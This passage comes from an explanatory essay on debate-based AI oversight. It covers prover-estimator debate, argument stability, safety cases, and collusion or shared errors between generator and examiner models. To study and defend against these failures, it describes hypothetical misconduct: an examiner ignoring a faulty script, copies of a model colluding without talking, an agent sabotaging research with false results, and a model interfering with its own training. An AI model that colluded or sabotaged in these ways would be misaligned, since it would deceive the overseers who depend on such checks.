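6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the verdict takes the place of the calculated probability.

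The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. For example, suppose the estimator gave a claim a 90% chance of being true and the prover called that too high. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply only 70%, its estimates are inconsistent, and the prover gains in proportion to the 20-point difference.

Suppose a false claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can identify it. In an ordinary debate, the opponent has to pick the false one and will miss it nine times out of ten. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and a 0% chance that all ten are true. This is consistent with its estimate that the whole claim is false, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison.

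The prover could then pick one of the ten and say that 90% is too low. If a person judges that subclaim next, nine times in ten it is true and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The prover gains nothing on average, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. An honest estimator therefore only needs to give probabilities that the prover can't improve on, even if it can't find the flaw.

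A truthful prover still ends with a net gain. If the estimator rates a true claim as unlikely, it must either contradict itself in a later round or disagree with the person at the end. The stakes rise quickly enough that the prover's gain at that point outweighs any earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that can hold it to roughly these rewards without needing much more computing power. But their proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but leaves open whether training would find one. The computing power the estimator needs also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee is also about average rewards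 during training, so an editor can't use it to judge how far to trust a single debate about a single paper.

The two sides must also have similar knowledge. In the comments below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language summary of the protocol, Irving said that a stronger or very different prover could probably make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

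### Are research arguments stable enough?

A dishonest estimator can exploit a true claim that depends on many subclaims. If all 100 subclaims must be true for the claim to hold, the estimator can deny the claim by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and giving each a 99% chance of being true. Each of these estimates is wrong by only one percentage point, so the prover gains little by challenging any of them.

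Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the prover can find a stable argument. A split of an argument into subclaims is "ρ-stable" if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 400 of 600 studies do. The majority disappears if 100 of those 400 are wrong. If the 100 are chosen at random, each of the 400 has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 1/0.25, or 4. By the same calculation, ρ is 2.25 if 90% of the studies favour the drug and 51 if only 51% do, regardless of the number of studies.

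The result of the chatbot paper also rests on many small judgements, since someone or something has to label each of the 1,000 answers. Suppose that 30 deceptive answers is the true count after training, down from 120. How stable the argument is then depends on what the paper claims:

| Claim | Labels that would have to be wrong to overturn it | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception fell | 90 of the 970 "not deceptive" labels | About 11 |
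| Deception fell by at least half | 31 of the 970 | About 31 |
| Exactly 30 answers were deceptive | Any one of the 1,000 | 1,000 |

The table treats all 1,000 labels as a single split, but the estimator would need too much computation for that. The prover would have to split the claim over several levels, and the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ*ᵈ*, where *d* is the number of levels. If the claim is the exact count and the prover halves it ten times, both subtotals have to be right at every level, so ρ is 2 and ρ*ᵈ* is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The protocol then saves no work over reading every answer. For the looser claims, the prover would have to find splits that keep ρ low at each level.

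Research papers also depend on assumptions, such as that the script works and that the test questions were not in the training data, and any one of these could overturn the result if it is false. Each assumption adds 1 to ρ, so a conclusion that needs 30 of them has a ρ of at least 30. Mathematical proofs are an extreme case because they usually need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest.

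Independent evidence can make an argument more stable, but Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge could tell that the evidence is independent. A thousand labels may look like a thousand pieces of evidence even though one script produced them all. A second experiment with a different script and new questions would probably strengthen the claim more than another thousand labels would.

Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the protocol did not solve her original examples. She objected that arguments in which errors accumulate did not qualify as stable under the 2025 definition. That definition also contained a mistake that affected the main theorem, and three new co-authors corrected it in the 2026 version. The new definition allows an argument that needs every subclaim to be true, but ρ then equals the number of subclaims and the protocol has no advantage over checking everything,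 so her objection still largely stands. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments could have built more stable arguments by using more independent lines of evidence.

If the prover knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, the protocol rejects the argument. This protects the judge against false claims, but some true ones are lost. Nobody has measured how often researchers can find stable arguments for their results, so we don't know how many true research claims would be lost.

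No one has shown that models can learn the protocol. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play both prover and estimator in debates about questions from QuALITY, a dataset of long stories. The smallest estimator was right about 60% of the time and didn't clearly improve, and its prover's reward stayed mostly negative. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

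Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this kind of training can teach, and say model size alone doesn't explain it. But their largest run used a model that is small by current standards and lasted only 120 training steps, so size could still be the main cause. They don't regard the result as a refutation. They never tested arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

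### How much a person has to read

If the opponent can find the error, the judge has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits, or single yes-or-no facts, the judge must look up.

As in the simplest doubly efficient debate, the judge checks only the step that the opponent disputes. For a computation of *m* steps, the judge reads log₂ *m* bits to learn which step that is, and then three more for the step's result and its two inputs:

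bits the judge reads = log₂ *m* + 3.

That is 13 bits for 1,024 steps, 23 for a million and 43 for a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of growth is enough for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. They also prove that the judge can't read much less. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read about 20 bits, and choosing at random what to read would save at most about three.

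These figures count only the judge's work, and the proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the analysis with eight errors among 1,024 steps, the judge would need to read only 13 bits, but an opponent that had to guess would point to a correct step 99.2% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge would need to read with realistic debaters or actual language models. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because checking one step of a computation takes a moment, while deciding whether an answer is deceptive may take several minutes, and two people may disagree.

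### What a safety case would still need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In the paper's scenario, an AI company gives an agent research tasks that would take a person one to three working weeks. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

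The argument has four main parts, and none is complete:

| What the developer must show | What is still missing |
| --- | --- |
| Training has taught the models to debate about as well as they can | Proof that the models aren't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward, and evidence that training can find the best strategies in a realistic time |
| Models that debate well usually give correct answers | Evidence that the arguments are stable, that judges make few systematic errors, and that words keep the same meaning throughout |
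| Accuracy won't fall once the company uses the agent | Evidence that continued training would correct any decline quickly enough |
| The remaining errors can't add up to unacceptable harm | Evidence that the agent can't do serious damage even if every error is as harmful as possible |

The first part matters because a model might avoid a good counterargument that it doesn't want training to reinforce. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of protection against this a major gap. They expect reliable human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements, and they give no evidence for stability. The 2026 proof for prover-estimator debate supplies some of the second part, but only for arguments that are already stable.

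Another proposal is to add a check on the finished paper. A version of the model trained for the purpose debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. Repeated debates help if each has a reasonable chance of finding an error. With a 0.8% chance each time, 100 debates would still miss the error about 46% of the time. The check might also pass a misleading paper whose statements are all true.

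Prover-estimator debate also doesn't guard against a word that changes meaning from one subclaim to the next. Cross-examination does, but it can't deal with obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol will combine elements of both.

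## What if the two models collude or share the same mistake?

Every procedure described so far relies on an examiner or opposing debater to object when a claim is false. If it doesn't object, the claim appears to have survived scrutiny. But a false claim could go unchallenged in three ways. The two models may have agreed to cooperate, they may act as if they had agreed without ever communicating, or they may both believe the same false thing.

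In the chatbot paper, an examiner that can read every file might still accept the faulty script's count of 30 deceptive answers:

| Case | Why the examiner accepts the figure |
| --- | --- |
| Agreed cooperation | The generator asks it to overlook the script, and it goes along with this |
| Compatible behaviour without communication | It finds the fault but keeps quiet, because it expects other models to do the same when they examine its own work |
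| Shared honest error | It writes its own script, which also counts unreadable answers as "not deceptive", and gets 30 as well |

The judge could read the same transcript whether the models collude or share a mistake, so a rule such as "accept the claim if both debaters end up agreeing" fails in both cases. Agreement supports a claim only if the models agree more often on true claims than on false ones. Colluding models can agree on any claim, true or false, and models with the same blind spot agree on the false claims they both miss.

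### Whether opposed rewards prevent collusion

If the winner of a debate gets one point and the loser gets none, the total is one point whatever the debaters do, so no bargain can leave both better off. An examiner that keeps quiet about the script gives up a point and gets nothing in return. The two could agree to take turns winning, but each would then average half a point, which evenly matched debaters would get anyway, and either could gain by breaking the deal. Training should therefore discourage collusion.

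The argument works only if the models' rewards are opposed. If a draw doesn't reduce either model's reward, both can settle for one. An ordinary model instructed to be critical, like the reviewer in ARIS, may have no reward at stake.

Even strictly opposed rewards only shape how a model behaves during training and don't determine what it aims for later. One model might learn to win debates because it values exposing errors and another because winning brought high scores, and nobody could tell them apart until the scoring stopped.

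Suppose two debaters each value winning at 1 and some shared outcome outside the debate at 10, such as the use of the paper's training method on the next model. By exposing the script, the examiner would gain 1 and lose 10. The debaters' interests therefore mostly coincide, even though only one of them can win the debate.

Shared weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network) make collusion more likely. If the generator and the examiner are copies of one model, they share any aim that training produced. They also don't need to communicate to collude, because each can predict whether the other will be lenient by considering what it would do in the other's place.

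Debate theory still gives a reason to use copies of one model, because the proof about NEXP requires debaters with the same knowledge. Using two different models reduces the risk of collusion, but the examiner may then lack the generator's knowledge of a flaw and miss it.

### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, argues in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that collusion between AI systems depends on conditions that developers can control. He disputes the view that sufficiently capable systems would inevitably cooperate against their overseers, which would make it pointless to have one check another. Collusion is harder, he says, when there are many systems that differ in design, training, knowledge and goals, when they have little contact and no memory of earlier dealings, when they don't expect to meet again,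 and when they can gain by exposing one another.

Developers could have some systems propose solutions and others criticise those solutions. A deceptive plan would work only if every system able to expose it stayed silent, but no system could be sure that the others would.

Using more examiners, and more varied ones, might help. If each examiner has a 90% chance of going along with a deception and they decide independently, all ten in a group would go along 35% of the time, and all twenty in a larger group 12% of the time. But if the examiners are copies that always decide alike, the chance that they all go along stays at 90% however many there are.

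One objection is that real systems may be less diverse than they appear. Companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods, so their decisions about whether to collude could be correlated. This casts doubt on whether developers can meet Drexler's conditions, which require real differences between systems.

Capable systems might also coordinate without communicating, by working out what similar systems would do, so blocking messages between them is not enough to prevent collusion. This kind of coordination is harder for systems that differ, because they have to arrive at the same plan as well as share a goal.

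Several examiners also protect no better than one if only one of them is capable enough to find the flaw. If that examiner stayed silent, the flaw would go unreported. Even if an examiner did report a deception, a weak judge might be unable to tell the report from a false accusation.

The conditions that hinder collusion also hinder research. A project that lasts weeks needs memory and shared files, and an examiner that asks follow-up questions has to exchange messages with the generator. Drexler makes a good case that collusion is not inevitable, but a developer would still have to show that a particular pair of models was not colluding.

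### The arithmetic of shared errors

Honest errors can overlap without anyone having an interest in hiding them. Let *p* be how often each model is wrong about some kind of question, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. If *ρ* is 0, an error by one model makes an error by the other no more likely. If *ρ* is 1, they always go wrong on the same questions. Then

P(both wrong) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

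The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong on 1% of questions when their errors are independent and on 5.5% when *ρ* is 0.5.

Dividing by *p* gives the share of the generator's errors that the examiner also makes, *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*). The table applies this formula to yes-or-no questions, on which two wrong models always give the same answer.

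| *ρ* | Both wrong | Share of the generator's errors that the examiner also makes | Agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 77.5% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 1 |

Without an examiner, 10% of the generator's claims would be false. Of the claims on which the two models agree, 1.2% are false if their errors are independent and 6% are false if *ρ* is 0.5. If the models collude on every claim, the last row applies, and their agreement provides no evidence.

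The problem remains even with better models. If each model is wrong only 1% of the time but *ρ* is still 0.5, the examiner shares 50.5% of the generator's errors, only a slightly smaller proportion than before. If their errors were independent, it would share 1%.

Training can also raise the correlation. Suppose each model's error rate *p* is 10%, the correlation *ρ* between their errors is 0.5, and the generator learns to avoid exactly the errors the examiner catches. The generator's error rate falls to 5.5%, but the examiner shares every error that remains. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same effect with human reviewers, where training on people's approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those people are least likely to notice.

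### How much do models' mistakes overlap?

Researchers have measured the overlap mainly on multiple-choice questions. An older measure, error consistency, compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. When two models have equal error rates, error consistency equals *ρ*.

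*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each option. The paper applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

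Goel and colleagues also tested whether judges favor models similar to themselves. Nine models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

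A related question is how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two large sets of results:

| Source of the results | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if they chose among wrong answers at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
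| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages are not values of *ρ*, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. If both models are wrong on 5.5% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they agree on a wrong answer to 3.3% of all questions. On the other 2.2%, the judge at least has their disagreement as a warning.

As in the other study, the errors of more accurate models overlapped more. Kim and colleagues also found that a judge that uses its own answers as the key overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks shared errors as correct. It underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

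*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested answered incorrectly. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one of these questions, and 36 did so on six more. The answer key may be wrong on some such questions, which would make shared errors look more common than they are.

Two models can also choose the same wrong answer because models in general tend to choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair shares a wrong answer with how often other models choose that answer to the same question. This helps show whether the two models are unusually alike, though the shared error misleads a judge either way.

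Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right, so someone who could work out which model to believe each time would do far better than a vote. A debate might help with this if the model in the minority can point to evidence, such as the text of the law.

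### Three models and 108 health claims

Naked Science's *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации*, a Russian news report, describes a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* that examined agreement between models. Researchers at HSE University in St Petersburg had ten models label 108 health claims as true, false or disputed, and compared the results with labels they had assigned themselves with help from medical specialists. The claims covered vaccination, genetically modified food, fitness, alternative medicine and vitamins. The three strongest models agreed on 90 of the claims, and 28 of those unanimous verdicts (31%) were wrong.

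A vote among three models was right on 67.6% of all the claims, about as often as one reliable model. If these were the same three models, the vote was right on 69% of the claims where they agreed (62 of 90) and 61% of those where they did not (11 of 18), so their agreement was barely a sign that they were right.

However, Dmitry Beskromny, the founder of a communications agency, points out in Эксперт's *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья* that in 26 of the 28 errors, the models called a claim "disputed" when the experts had marked it true or false. For example, the experts marked as false the claim that rosehip tea raises blood sugar, but the models called it disputed because someone might add sugar or honey.

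The models used "disputed" for almost 60% of claims, while the experts used it for 26%. When the models gave a definite verdict, they were right 87–96% of the time. So the 31% mostly reflects a shared habit of hedging, and the models seldom endorsed a falsehood together. It might also partly reflect where the experts drew the fuzzy line between "false" and "disputed". Two models reviewing a research paper could share this habit. If both say more evidence is needed whatever the paper contains, their agreement doesn't help an editor tell sound papers from flawed ones.

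### Ten papers that share one assumption

A similar problem arises when someone combines the findings of several papers. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten AI-written papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing its own goal). Scheming looks very unlikely if the papers are treated as independent evidence. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong.

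Suppose ten papers report that the chatbot's training method works. If it doesn't work, each paper has a 10% chance of reporting success by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten papers make one is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten used a scoring script with the same fault, which makes any training method look successful, the chance of ten false reports is about 5%.

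Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to three sources: AI agents share weights, training data and training methods, human reviewers share biases, and papers share assumptions and methods. They expect the first source to make AI-written research more correlated than human research. They set sabotage aside, so their argument applies even if every agent is honest.

Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal how they depend on each other. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a third person writes "heads" if the coins differ and "tails" if they match. Any two of the three results are independent, but any two determine the third. Papers can depend on each other in the same way, so a single *ρ* for each pair of models doesn't fully describe a panel of examiners or a body of research. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training,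 every paper that assumed models could not do this becomes unreliable at once.

Debate has no good way to deal with this, according to Bowkis and colleagues. Debate settles one step in a chain of deductions, but an overall assessment of a model's safety combines many uncertain results. Each of ten papers could survive its own debate, and the conclusion drawn from all ten could still be too confident. The debaters could argue about whether the papers are independent, but settling that also requires a hard judgement about the whole body of work.

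Prover-estimator debate comes closer to representing such links, because the estimator assigns a probability to every combination of subclaims. But a person judges only one remaining claim at the end, and that verdict can't show whether two subclaims tend to fail together.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on which, as safety analysts do in engineering. They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the accuracy of its predictions would show how much the new studies had kept. An agent could instead pick out the most important papers, but the result would depend on its judgement about which ones matter.

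### Choosing a less similar examiner

Using an examiner from another model family is the easiest remedy, but it may help less than people expect. Kim and colleagues estimate from the HuggingFace results that two models that differ in both company and basic architecture choose the same wrong answer about 14 percentage points less often than two that share both. That still leaves agreement at around 40% for models of average accuracy, about three times the level expected by chance. A Google model and a Writer model on the Helm leaderboard gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Goel and colleagues add that using a different kind of network may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse.

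It would be better to choose the examiner by its measured overlap with the generator. Someone could give both models questions with known answers and compare their errors. A less similar examiner may also be less accurate, though. Suppose the generator is wrong 10% of the time, and compare two possible examiners:

| Examiner | Error rate | *ρ* with the generator | Generator's errors it disagrees with | Generator's right answers it disagrees with |
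| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar and accurate | 10% | 0.5 | 45% | 5% |
| Different and weaker | 20% | 0.2 | 56% | 17% |

The weaker examiner catches more errors than the stronger one, but it also disputes more than three times as many true claims. Which is better depends on how much work it takes to check each objection.

There is some evidence that it helps when two models know different things. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 model pairs and 15 tasks, and the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two were less alike. They did not test debate, and they caution that this result is a correlation and that nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

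Isolating a copy of the generator limits collusion but doesn't prevent shared mistakes. A copy that hasn't seen the rest of the conversation can't adjust its answer to protect the generator or receive a message sent later. But it has the same weights and so the same false beliefs. If asked to count the deceptive answers again, it may write a new script with the same mistake. Isolated copies could also cooperate by guessing what each other would do.

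Telling a model to disagree doesn't make it independent. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three sets of questions, 13–22% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on a harder set, 79% were. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous votes. When the researchers showed the model retrieved evidence against the answer, 14.0–26.5% of wrong votes and 3.3–5.5% of right ones changed, so most wrong votes remained. The evidence had nearly as strong an effect with a neutral instruction, so it seems to matter much more than the assigned role.

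### Testing and rewarding the examiner

An editor could insert errors into some papers and see whether the examiner reports them. This would reveal an examiner that misses errors or doesn't report them, and the editor wouldn't need to know whether it is colluding, mistaken or careless. If the examiner reports 60 of 100 planted errors, it probably catches between 50% and 70% of errors of that kind. Giving the same papers to several examiners would also show which ones miss the same errors.

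Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The results would show which kinds of error each kind of review misses. They also suggest using research problems that people solved after the models' training ended, since the researchers know the answers but the models don't.

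As in the clinical-trials study, high recall on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones, because people can only plant errors they know how to make. A dishonest examiner could also report only the errors that look planted. To prevent this, the planted errors would have to resemble mistakes that generators make, and the examiner should not be able to tell which papers contain them.

Rewarding the examiner for confirmed faults gives it a reason to report them. Suppose it gains three points when someone confirms a fault and loses one when a report turns out to be wrong. It then gains points on average by reporting any fault with more than a 25% chance of confirmation. A higher penalty would produce fewer false alarms but also fewer reports of subtle faults.

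The confirmation has to come from outside the two models. Another model with the same blind spot will reject a correct report, and the examiner can earn points by persuading a weak judge. Ding and colleagues note that the AI research systems whose results are easiest to audit rely on an automatic check, such as running a proposed program or having a computer verify a proof. They also report that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated the work of ChemCrow, a chemistry system built on GPT-4.

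Like the rewards in debate, these rewards don't determine what the examiner will aim for once they stop. They also steer it towards faults that somebody can confirm. An examiner rewarded this way would have good reason to count the chatbot's deceptive answers again from the raw data, but little reason to question whether a refusal should count as honest.
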